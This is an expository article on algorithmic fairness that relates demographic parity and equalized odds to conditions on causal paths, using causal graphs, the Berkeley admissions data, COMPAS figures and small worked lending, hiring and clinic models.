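# Demographic parity and equalized odds as conditions on causal paths

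## Background: two group fairness criteria and the language of causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning and statistics that deals with predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. Much of the field concerns a sensitive attribute, A, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or religion whose influence on predictions is in question. Demographic parity and equalized odds, two of the standard criteria, compare how often people in different groups receive a given prediction. Neither criterion refers to causes, although people often explain them in causal terms ("race should not affect the decision"). Under a separate family of explicitly causal definitions, fairness depends on whether A influenced the prediction, and by what route.

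### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Let Y be the true label, X the features available to a model, and Ŷ the model's prediction. In the simplest case Y and Ŷ are each 0 or 1, with 1 for the positive outcome, and A separates two groups, 0 and 1. Demographic parity is the condition that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity is written Ŷ ⊥ A, which means that knowing a person's group gives no information about the prediction. Anyone can check it without knowing who would really have repaid, which is a large practical advantage. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, point out that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for an equivalent test when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation.

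Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pressed two objections that earlier researchers had raised. A lender could accept good risks in one group and an equal share of bad risks in the other, and still pass. And if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, fails. They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only people who have the same true label:

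P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds is the conditional independence Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. For y = 1, it requires groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with a positive label who get a positive prediction. For y = 0, it requires them to have the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group.

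COMPAS, a risk score used in US pretrial decisions, fails both criteria. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) give the figures for Broward County, Florida, in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. COMPAS put 58 percent of black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants in the medium or high risk categories, which count as the "positive" prediction even though they are the unwelcome one. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of people who did not reoffend but were put in those categories, were 44.9 percent for black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. The true positive rates were about 72 and 52 percent. The company behind COMPAS defended it with a third criterion, calibration, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share have Y = 1 in every group. Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*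 that calibration and equalized odds are incompatible except in trivial cases.

### Why the two criteria rarely hold together

Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict, and the reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let pₐ = P(Y = 1 | A = a) be the base rate in group a, the share of the group whose true label is positive. The people in group a who receive a positive prediction are the true positives plus the false positives, so the group's selection rate is

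P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = pₐ · TPRₐ + (1 − pₐ) · FPRₐ

Under equalized odds the two error rates no longer depend on the group, and the expression becomes

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · pₐ

The selection rate is then a linear function of the base rate. It equals FPR for a group in which nobody has Y = 1, and TPR for a group in which everybody does. The gap between the two groups' selection rates is (TPR − FPR)(p₁ − p₀). Demographic parity requires that gap to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, people with positive and negative labels are equally likely to receive a positive prediction, so the prediction is independent of the label.

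Bargh and colleagues give the example of an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply and a tenth of the young workers repay on time. With a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 30 percent in both groups, the bank preselects 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young. It can preselect 30 percent of each group and keep the TPR at 70 percent, but then the FPR has to be 10 percent for the experienced workers and about 26 percent for the young. Demographic parity and equalized odds both hold if the TPR and FPR are each 30 percent in both groups, which the bank could achieve by choosing 30 percent of applicants at random.

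How much this matters depends on the base rates. In Broward County, 52 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for black defendants as it had for white defendants, the gap in risk ratings would have been just under 4 percentage points by the formula. The actual gap was 25 points. So a score can violate demographic parity by a wide margin for reasons that have little to do with base rates.

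The result also depends on the label having only two values. Suppose job performance is low, middling or high, and a model gives positive predictions to 20, 50 and 80 percent of people in those classes, respectively, regardless of group. One group is half low and half high, and the other is all middling. Each group then has a selection rate of 50 percent, and both criteria hold even though the prediction depends on the label.

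### A causal graph for hiring

The usual tool for representing what causes what, which the algebra so far leaves out, is a causal graph. It consists of variables and arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first has a direct causal influence on the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright.

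For example, an employer might want to predict which applicants would do a job well, with religion as the sensitive attribute. Religion affects what people study. The region where someone grew up affects their religion and, through the local schools, their score on an aptitude test.

| Variable | Meaning | Structural equation |
|---|---|---|
| C | Region of upbringing | C = N₁ |
| A | Religion | A = f₂(C, N₂) |
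| M | Degree subject | M = f₃(A, N₃) |
| T | Test score | T = f₄(C, N₄) |
| Y | Would do the job well | Y = f₅(M, T, N₅) |
| Ŷ | Prediction | Ŷ = h(M, T) |

Each structural equation computes one variable from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term N, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. Evaluating the equations from top to bottom produces one applicant, and doing so many times produces a population with a definite joint distribution.

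The last row differs from the others because the employer writes its equation. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) treats a predictor as a node with no children whose parents are its inputs, so leaving A out of the inputs removes only one possible arrow, A → Ŷ. This employer never looks at religion, but religion still affects the prediction through degree subject. The lack of children is also an assumption, and it fails when people act on a prediction in ways that change the outcome, for instance by training the applicants with low scores.

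### Paths, blocking and faithfulness

A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. On a directed path they all point the same way, and influence travels only along directed paths. The graph has four paths between A and Ŷ:

- A → M → Ŷ
- A ← C → T → Ŷ
- A → M → Y ← T → Ŷ
- A ← C → T → Y ← M → Ŷ

Only the path A → M → Ŷ is directed, and M is its mediator. The path through C and T carries association between religion and the prediction, but no influence of religion. Applicants from a region with good schools score well and also tend to share a religion, so religion and the prediction are associated. Such dependence, which does not come from A influencing the prediction, is called spurious association, and C is called a common cause.

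On each of the remaining two paths, two arrows point into Y, which makes Y a collider. A collider blocks association along a path unless we condition on it, that is, look only at cases where it has a given value. In this graph, degree subject and test score are independent among applicants from one region. They are generally dependent among applicants from that region who also do the job well, because a person who succeeded with an unsuitable degree probably had a high test score to make up for it.

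*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) gives the general rule. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a mediator or common cause that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S. In the hiring graph, {M, C} d-separates A from Ŷ, so once we know an applicant's degree and region, religion adds no information about the prediction. The empty set does not d-separate them, because A → M → Ŷ and A ← C → T → Ŷ are both open.

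Separation in the graph guarantees independence in the data, but variables joined by an open path can still be independent, because effects along several paths can cancel. Baer and colleagues give a numerical example that can be adapted to hiring. Suppose A shifts two mediators, M₁ = 3A + E₁ and M₂ = 2A + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are noise, and the employer scores applicants by −2M₁ + 3M₂. Substituting gives −6A + 6A − 2E₁ + 3E₂. The A terms cancel, so the score is independent of A despite two open directed paths.

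Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs, so that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. This is reasonable to assume about nature. *Graphical Causal Models*, an online introduction, compares a violation to an elaborate conspiracy among the distributions, which almost any change in one of them would destroy. The assumption is less safe for predictors, because somebody chooses their weights. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally in the design of predictors, and a designer who tunes a model until its output is independent of A may well produce one.

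### Interventions and potential outcomes

Observing that A = 1 differs from making A = 1. The notation do(A = a) stands for an intervention, which replaces the equation for A by the constant a and so deletes every arrow into A. All the other equations stay as they were. (What it could mean to set someone's race or sex is contested, and the notation takes the idea for granted.)

A numerical example based on the hiring graph shows the difference. Suppose the two regions have equal populations, and A = 1 for 80 percent of people in one and 20 percent in the other. People with A = 1 have a 60 percent chance of holding a relevant degree, and people with A = 0 have a 40 percent chance. In the region where A = 1 is common, 70 percent of people pass the test, compared with 30 percent in the other region. The employer predicts success for anyone who has a relevant degree and passes the test.

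| | A = 1 | A = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: P(Ŷ = 1 \| A = a) | 37.2% | 15.2% | 22 points |
| Intervention: P(Ŷ = 1 \| do(A = a)) | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

The intervention cuts the arrow from region to religion, so both groups now have the same mix of regions and the same pass rate of 50 percent. Only the influence through degree subject remains. The observed gap is more than twice as large because it also includes the spurious association through C.

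Nobody has to carry out the intervention to get the second row. Since C blocks the only open path that enters A by an arrow, one can compare the groups within each region and then average over the regions in their population shares:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, C = c) · P(C = c)

Chiappa and Isaac call this back-door adjustment. It requires data on suitable variables and a correct graph. Nobody could tell from A and Ŷ alone how much of the 22 points is influence.

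Potential outcomes express the same idea for individuals. Ŷₐ is the prediction a given person would receive under do(A = a), with that person's noise terms held fixed. For example, suppose an applicant with A = 0 passed the test but has no relevant degree, so Ŷ₀ = 0. Whether Ŷ₁ is 1 depends on whether this person would have studied something else if they had a different religion. The employer knows h exactly but cannot determine this from it, because the answer depends on f₃ and N₃. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their A been different, so it is a condition on pairs such as Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026) lists potential outcomes, structural equations and directed acyclic graphs as the three main frameworks for causal questions. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) describes the formal relations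 between structural equations and potential outcomes.

### What the group criteria leave out

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ. Demographic parity and equalized odds are both oblivious. If each variable is binary, this distribution consists of eight probabilities, which an outsider can estimate without seeing inside the model. Hardt and colleagues consider this a strength because scores are often proprietary, and using more than the joint distribution requires assumptions about particular features, which they wanted to avoid.

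The drawback is that the criteria do not distinguish between the ways A can affect the decision. In the hiring example, demographic parity fails by 22 points. It would fail by the same amount if the whole gap came from degree subject, from regional schooling, or from an employer who read religion off the form and favoured one group. Most people would judge those cases differently. Adding the features X to the list of probabilities is not enough to tell them apart, since different causal graphs can generate identical data.

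Equalized odds has a further problem because it takes the label Y as given. Chiappa and Isaac observe that a perfect predictor satisfies it even when A influenced Y unfairly, and then reproduces that influence in full. In their policing example, patrols concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white, so residents' arrest records partly reflect where the police were. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly also reproduces this effect of patrol location.

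Hardt and colleagues nevertheless explain equalized odds as letting Ŷ depend on A "but only through the target variable Y". Read literally, this describes directed paths from A to Ŷ, which the eight probabilities do not specify.

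## The path condition, with no permitted mediator or with the true label as the only one

A rule about the directed paths from A to Ŷ has to specify which of them are allowed. A strict rule allows none, while a looser one allows only some. Many papers on causal fairness introduce the looser kind through a case of suspected sex discrimination at an American university.

### The Berkeley admissions case

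In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, considered 12,763 applicants to its 101 graduate departments. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, report that it admitted 44.2 percent of the 8,442 men and 34.6 percent of the 4,321 women. If A is an applicant's sex and Ŷ is the admission decision, demographic parity fails by almost 10 points. (People made this decision, not a model, but the definitions apply to both.)

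The gap prompted a study by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). They found no comparable gap within departments. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, and men to departments that were easier. A textbook extract of the same name, by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), lists the six largest departments, which had over a third of all applicants:

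| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Just over half of these men applied to departments 1 and 2, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7 percent of the women did. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, although their overall rate was 15 points lower than the men's. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Freedman and colleagues also averaged the departmental rates for each sex, using the same weights for both: each department's share of all 4,526 applicants. The averages are 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

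Sex (A) could influence admission (Ŷ) along two directed paths. One is A → M → Ŷ, where M is the department a person applied to. The other is the arrow A → Ŷ, which would mean that committees treated men and women differently. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees showed no pattern of discrimination. That conclusion clears the university only if influence through M is acceptable, and some critics dispute that it is.

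### Unresolved discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues turned this reading of the Berkeley case into a general definition. They start with a causal graph and a list of designated mediators, which they call resolving variables. These are variables that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if it meets both of these conditions:

- V is not itself a designated mediator.
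- At least one directed path from A to V passes through no designated mediator.

The path condition requires that Ŷ have no unresolved discrimination, meaning that every directed path from A to Ŷ must pass through a designated mediator. If department (M) is the designated mediator at Berkeley, the condition permits A → M → Ŷ but not A → Ŷ. Paths that contain a common cause or a collider don't count, because they aren't directed.

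Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats any influence of A as suspect unless the influence passes through a designated mediator. They contrast it with a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts any influence of A except through listed proxies for A, such as a person's name.

A path is acceptable if any variable on it is a designated mediator. Suppose school counsellors steer girls away from mathematics, so women later apply less often to engineering departments. The path from sex to admission then runs through counselling, school subjects and department. Designating department makes the whole path acceptable, including the counselling. Someone who objects to the counselling but not to free choice of subject cannot express that by designating department, because both kinds of influence pass through it. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a fuller treatment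 would judge each path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice.

Because the definition applies to any variable, a designer can use it to choose features before training a model. Every directed path to Ŷ passes through one of the model's inputs. The path condition therefore holds if A is not an input and each input is either a designated mediator or free of unresolved discrimination. In the hiring example, the test score qualifies because religion does not influence it, while degree subject qualifies only if the employer designates it as a mediator.

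### No designated mediator

If no mediators are designated, the path condition holds only when there is no directed path from A to Ŷ. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of demographic parity, and it matches how people often explain that criterion in causal terms.

The analogue does not require A and Ŷ to be independent. Suppose the employer in the hiring example stops using degree subject and predicts success for everyone who passes the test. Religion then has no influence on the prediction. But region of upbringing affects both religion and test scores, so 62 percent of applicants with A = 1 receive a positive prediction, compared with 38 percent of those with A = 0. This 24-point gap is slightly larger than the 22-point gap when the employer also used degree subject. The gap disappears under the intervention do(A = a), where half of the applicants pass for either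 value of a.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note that causal definitions of fairness generally permit such gaps. In their example, history shapes both a person's race and their socioeconomic status at birth, and that status affects whether an employer hires them. The association this creates between race and hiring is not an effect of race in the graph. They add that research on health disparities uses a different convention and includes the part of a disparity that comes through socioeconomic status at birth. Anyone who thinks the employer's 24-point gap is unfair needs a different condition, such as demographic parity.

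### The true label as the only designated mediator

If Y is the only designated mediator, every directed path from A to Ŷ must pass through Y. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' phrase about Ŷ depending on A only through the target variable, read literally, means the same thing.

Two small models show what the path condition allows. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the predictor copies a single binary feature X, so Ŷ = X.

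The clinic model has the graph A → Y → X → Ŷ. Of the people who come to a clinic, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women have a disease (Y = 1). The disease affects the result of a test, X, which is correct 80 percent of the time for sick and healthy people of either sex. The clinic diagnoses everyone who tests positive.

The lender model has the arrows A → X → Y and X → Ŷ. Among loan applicants, 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have a steady job (X = 1). A steady job raises the probability of repaying (Y = 1) from 20 percent to 80 percent for both sexes. The lender approves everyone with a steady job.

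The clinic's true and false positive rates are 80 and 20 percent for both sexes by construction. It diagnoses 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 percent of the men and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44 percent of the women. For the lender, the same sums show that 56 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women would repay. Men who have a steady job and would repay are 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of male applicants, so the true positive rate for men is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 percent. For women it is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73 percent.

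| | Clinic: men | Clinic: women | Lender: men | Lender: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 56% | 44% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 86% | 73% | 80% | 80% |

The clinic satisfies both equalized odds and the path condition with Y as the only permitted mediator, because sex influences the diagnosis only by influencing who is ill. The lender satisfies neither condition, because the path A → X → Ŷ does not pass through Y. Among people who would repay, women are less likely than men to get a loan because they are less likely to have a steady job.

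Both models use the same rule and are right 80 percent of the time. They differ only in the direction of the arrow between X and Y, and exchanging the two variables turns one model into the other. The clinic's error rates therefore reappear in the table as the lender's shares of correct predictions. Both models fail demographic parity and violate the path condition when no mediator is permitted.

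### When the features are causes of the label

Most models that lenders, employers and courts use are more like the lender example than the clinic example. They use existing facts, such as income, education or past convictions, to forecast something that has not happened yet. In these cases, designating Y as a permitted mediator does not permit any causal path.

The reason is that a directed path through Y has to leave Y again and reach Ŷ through one of the model's inputs. That input would be a descendant of Y. If every input is a cause of Y, direct or indirect, the graph would then contain a chain of arrows from the input to Y and back to the input, which a causal graph rules out. So no directed path from A to Ŷ runs through Y. The path condition with Y designated becomes the same as the path condition with an empty list, and both require that A have no influence on the prediction at all.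 (It would be enough for no input to be a descendant of Y, even if some inputs have nothing to do with Y.)

Training a model on labels does not create a path from the label to the prediction, because the labels used in training belong to past applicants. The graph describes one new applicant, for whom the prediction rule is already fixed.

The two causal analogues therefore coincide for any forecast built only from causes, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds themselves are distinct, and usually incompatible, whatever the direction of the arrows. This is true even if the forecast is perfectly accurate. Suppose that in the lender model everyone with a steady job repaid and nobody else did. The lender's predictions would then always be correct, so they would satisfy equalized odds. But sex would still influence them along A → X → Ŷ, so the path condition with Y designated would fail.

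In some tasks, the label causes the features. A disease produces symptoms, and a past fraud leaves traces in the accounts. A model can also use both causes and effects of the label. If the clinic used smoking as well as the test result, and sex influenced smoking, which influenced the disease, then designating Y as the permitted mediator would cover the path through the test but not the path from smoking straight to the diagnosis.

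A lender who thinks it acceptable for sex to affect lending insofar as it affects repayment therefore cannot express this view by designating repayment as a permitted mediator. The lender has to designate the features that carry the effect, such as having a steady job, and defend each one. The lender model satisfies the path condition when X is designated.

### Holding the designated mediators fixed

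The path condition is a condition on arrows. It takes no account of how strong an influence is, or of whether several influences cancel. Another family of definitions uses interventions instead. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, call a predictor K-fair, where K is a set of variables that excludes A and Ŷ, if for every value k

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

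A predictor is K-fair if changing A doesn't change the distribution of predictions when we set the variables in K to the same values for everyone. Salimi and colleagues call a predictor "interventionally fair" if this holds for every possible K, including the empty set. They consider this too restrictive in practice, and point out that Berkeley would fail because sex influenced admission through department. They therefore let users label some variables as admissible, their term for designated. A predictor is "justifiably fair" if it is K-fair for every K that contains all the admissible variables.

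*Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition for classifiers, in which K is just the admissible set. In its lending example, race and gender are sensitive, while the type and duration of the loan are admissible because they reflect what the applicant wants.

Any predictor that satisfies the path condition satisfies these definitions too. The intervention do(M = m) deletes every arrow into M, which cuts every directed path that passes through M. If every directed path from A to Ŷ passes through M, changing A can no longer affect Ŷ. Holding more variables fixed only deletes more arrows, so it cannot restore a path.

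The converse does not hold. A department could toss a coin for each applicant and admit men on heads and women on tails. Each applicant's result would depend on their sex, so the arrow A → Ŷ would exist, but half of each sex would get in, so changing A would not change the distribution of Ŷ. The employer's score −2M₁ + 3M₂ also satisfies Galhotra and colleagues' definition, even if neither mediator is admissible, because the influences of A through the two mediators cancel. But if we hold M₁ fixed, only the influence through M₂ remains, and the score rises by 6 when A goes from 0 to 1. This is why Salimi and colleagues also test larger sets than the admissible one.

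Holding Y fixed gives the expected results for the clinic and the lender. If we set everyone at the clinic to be ill, 80 percent of each sex test positive. If we set every loan applicant to repay, we delete the arrow from job to repayment but don't change who has a steady job, so the lender still approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. This 20-point gap is the whole influence of sex on approval, whereas the gap in true positive rates is only 13 points.

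Kilbertus and colleagues use a variant that averages over the designated mediator. They redraw M for everyone from its overall distribution, regardless of A, and then require that changing A leave the distribution of Ŷ unchanged. Freedman and colleagues' averages of 39 and 43 percent are estimates of the two rates this would produce in Berkeley's six largest departments. They are good estimates only if no common cause affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues recount that William Kruskal questioned this assumption in an exchange with Bickel.

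Averaging over departments can hide large gaps within them. Salimi and colleagues describe an imaginary college whose two departments choose applicants by their hobbies, which depend on sex. Department 1 admits 80 percent of the men who apply and 20 percent of the women, and department 2 reverses these rates. A fifth of the men and four fifths of the women apply to department 1, so the college as a whole admits 32 percent of each sex and demographic parity holds. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the averaged variant holds as well, because redrawing departments would give each sex an admission rate of 50 percent. But if we hold department fixed at either value, the admission rates for men and women differ by 60 percentage points.

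### Parity within levels of a mediator

Nobody can assign applicants to departments by intervention, so in practice people compare groups within each level of M as it occurs in the records:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, M = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, M = m), for every m

This is conditional parity, Ŷ ⊥ A | M. Salimi and colleagues say that Berkeley's admissions approximately satisfy it when M is department. The approximation is rough in department 1, where women's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher than men's.

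Mitchell and colleagues point out that conditional parity becomes equalized odds when the conditioning variable is Y. When it consists of all the features other than A, conditional parity becomes "unawareness", which a designer can achieve simply by not giving the model access to A. Each choice has a counterpart among the path conditions:

| Designated mediators | Path condition | Statistical criterion |
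|---|---|---|
| None | No directed path from A to Ŷ | Demographic parity: Ŷ ⊥ A |
| The true label | Every directed path passes through Y | Equalized odds: Ŷ ⊥ A \| Y |
| A chosen mediator | Every directed path passes through M | Conditional parity: Ŷ ⊥ A \| M |
| All features | No arrow A → Ŷ | Unawareness: Ŷ ⊥ A \| X |

Designating every feature as a permitted mediator makes both kinds of condition very easy to satisfy. A lender forbidden to use race could rely on postcode instead and still have perfect parity among applicants with the same postcode and other features.

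How closely the versions agree depends on the graph. Bhadane and colleagues compare them for Berkeley, assuming that no common causes link sex, department and admission. They prove that any model without the arrow A → Ŷ satisfies the interventional version, and that any model that satisfies the interventional version also satisfies conditional parity. If every department has applicants of both sexes, the interventional version and conditional parity are equivalent. Otherwise they can differ. If a department would reject every woman but no woman applies, conditional parity holds there by default, because there are no women to compare with the men. The interventional version fails, because it concerns what would happen if women did apply.

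Common causes can make conditional parity fail even when nobody has done anything objectionable. Salimi and colleagues describe a second imaginary college that admits all highly qualified applicants and no others. Half of the men and half of the women are highly qualified, so each sex has an admission rate of 50 percent. But qualifications also influence where people apply. Half of the women apply to each department, and 80 percent of those who choose department 1 are highly qualified, compared with 20 percent in department 2. Only 10 percent of the men apply to department 1, but all of them are highly qualified, as are 44.4 percent of the men who apply to department 2. These percentages are also the admission rates, so each department admits a larger share of its male applicants than of its female applicants.

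Conditional parity fails in both departments, to the disadvantage of women, although the college ignores sex. Department is a collider, so among people who chose the same department, sex is associated with qualifications. If we intervened to assign everyone to department 1, half of each sex would be qualified and half of each sex would be admitted. The interventional version of conditional parity, with department held fixed, is satisfied, and so is the path condition, because sex influences only department.

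Conditional parity is therefore not necessary for the path condition. Galhotra and colleagues show that it is sufficient for their interventional definition if faithfulness holds. Faithfulness implies that if Ŷ and A are independent given M, then M blocks every path between them. A directed path has no colliders, so M can block it only by lying on it. Every directed path from A to Ŷ therefore passes through M, and holding M fixed cuts them all.

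## How path conditions and statistical independence come apart

A path condition can hold when its statistical counterpart fails, and vice versa. Predictions can be statistically dependent on A even if A has no influence on them, and they can be independent of A even if A influences them. The four models below are minimal examples. A fair coin is a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and N is noise independent of A.

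| Model | Equations | Path condition | Statistical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | C is a fair coin; A = C; X = C; Ŷ = X | Holds with no designated mediator | Demographic parity fails |
| Cancellation | X = αA + N; Ŷ = X − αA | Fails with no designated mediator | Demographic parity holds |
| Collider | A and X are fair coins; Y = 1 if A = 1 or X = 1; Ŷ = X | Holds with Y designated | Equalized odds fails |
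| Perfect forecast | A influences X; Y = X; Ŷ = X | Fails with Y designated | Equalized odds holds |

### A common cause

In the common-cause model, everyone with A = 1 receives a positive prediction and nobody with A = 0 does, which is the largest possible gap. Yet A does not affect Ŷ. The only path between them is A ← C → X → Ŷ, and under do(A = a) half the population receives a positive prediction whether a is 0 or 1. The employer who used only test scores had a 24-point gap for the same reason.

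Baer and colleagues describe a car insurer that sets premiums by past traffic tickets. Personality affects both people's religion and how they drive, so premiums differ between religions and demographic parity fails, although changing someone's religion would not change their tickets. Equalized odds also fails, because conditioning on whether a person had an accident does not block the path through personality. Baer and colleagues regard the difference in premiums as spurious and would let the insurer use the tickets.

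### Influences that cancel

In the cancellation model, A raises credit scores by α points, and a lender subtracts α points from the score of everyone with A = 1. Substituting X = αA + N into Ŷ = X − αA gives Ŷ = N, so demographic parity holds. But when A goes from 0 to 1, the path A → X → Ŷ raises the prediction by α, and the arrow A → Ŷ lowers it by α.

According to *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022), if the prediction is independent of A, "there is clearly no causal effect" of A on it. In the cancellation model, this is true of the two influences added together, but not of either one alone. It can also be false of the total, because an influence can cancel a spurious association. Take the two regions of the hiring example, and suppose an employer accepts applicants at these rates:

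| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Region where A = 1 is common | 40% | 25% |
| Region where A = 1 is rare | 65% | 50% |
| Both regions together | 45% | 45% |

In each region, the acceptance rate is 15 points higher for applicants with A = 1 than for applicants with A = 0. But 80 percent of applicants with A = 1 live in the region with the lower acceptance rates, compared with 20 percent of applicants with A = 0, and the two differences offset each other. Demographic parity therefore holds, although changing A would change the acceptance rate by 15 points.

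One remedy is to test each kind of effect separately. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) uses Plečko and Bareinboim's definition of "causal statistical parity", which requires the direct effect of A, its effect through mediators and the spurious effect each to be zero. Both this employer and the lender who subtracts α violate this condition.

The cancellation model also shows that whether the path condition holds can depend on how one draws the graph. The condition fails if the graph shows A and X as the inputs to Ŷ. But each person's prediction equals N, so one could instead draw N as a variable with an arrow to Ŷ and leave out the arrows from A and X, and then the condition holds. Baer and colleagues draw the graph this way for a credit rating from which they have subtracted the average for the applicant's race.

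Drawing N as the input makes sense only if a person's N would stay the same if their A were different. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a case where it could change. Let X₀ and X₁ be the values of X that a person would have under A = 0 and A = 1, both normally distributed, and let Ŷ be the number of standard deviations by which the person's X exceeds their own group's mean. Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But the prediction a person would have received with a different A depends on the correlation ρ between X₀ and X₁. If ρ = 1, the prediction would have been the same. If ρ = 0.5, someone two standard deviations above the mean of group 0 would on average have been only one above the mean of group 1. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody has both values of A at once.

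Silva was responding to Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Silva had also co-written *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the causal criterion and illustrated it with the equation X = αA + N. With that equation, ρ is 1 by assumption, and a predictor built on N satisfies both criteria. Silva argues that without this assumption, demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

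### The label as a collider

The collider model could describe a lender. A = 1 means an applicant has relatives who would cover any missed payment, and X = 1 means the applicant has a steady job. Applicants repay if they have such relatives or a steady job. The lender ignores A and approves everyone with a steady job, which is half of each group.

Among applicants with A = 0, only those with a steady job would repay, and the lender approves all of them. Everyone with A = 1 would repay, but the lender approves only the half with a steady job. The true positive rates are 1 and 0.5, so equalized odds fails. The path condition holds whichever mediators we designate, because there is no directed path from A to Ŷ. The only path between them is A → Y ← X → Ŷ, which is closed until we condition on Y.

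A predictor can thus fail equalized odds because it ignores A. Baer and colleagues give a similar example in which the interest rate on a loan affects repayment but is independent of the applicant's race. A predictor that uses only the interest rate satisfies demographic parity but fails equalized odds, because race affects repayment through credit ratings.

The same problem arises with any designated mediator M that shares an unobserved cause U with the features, so that the graph is A → M ← U → X → Ŷ. Among people with the same M, A and U are generally dependent, so conditional parity fails even though A has no influence on Ŷ. This is why it failed in the imaginary college where qualifications affected both admission and choice of department.

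Baer and colleagues discuss a college that wants race to affect its dropout predictions only through test scores. In their graph, the interventional version of this requirement, which holds scores fixed, reduces to conditional parity given the score. They add that if the mediator shares causes with other variables, the reduction may need further adjustment, or the observed data may not be enough to check the requirement.

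Shared causes are hard to rule out when the designated mediator is the true label. Suppose age affects both the disease and the test result in the clinic model. Sex still influences the diagnosis only through the disease, so the path condition with Y designated holds. But if men are more prone to the disease at every age, healthy men and healthy women will generally differ in age, and therefore in their false positive rates.

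### An accurate forecast

The perfect-forecast model is the earlier lender whose predictions are always correct, so that equalized odds holds although the influence of A bypasses Y.

No real forecast is perfect, but an accurate one comes close to satisfying equalized odds without any change in how A influences it. Suppose again that 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have a steady job, and that having one predicts repayment correctly 99 percent of the time for both sexes. The true positive rates are then 99.3 percent for men and 98.5 percent for women, and the false positive rates are 1.5 and 0.7 percent. Both rates differ by less than one percentage point between the sexes, while approval rates still differ by 20 points.

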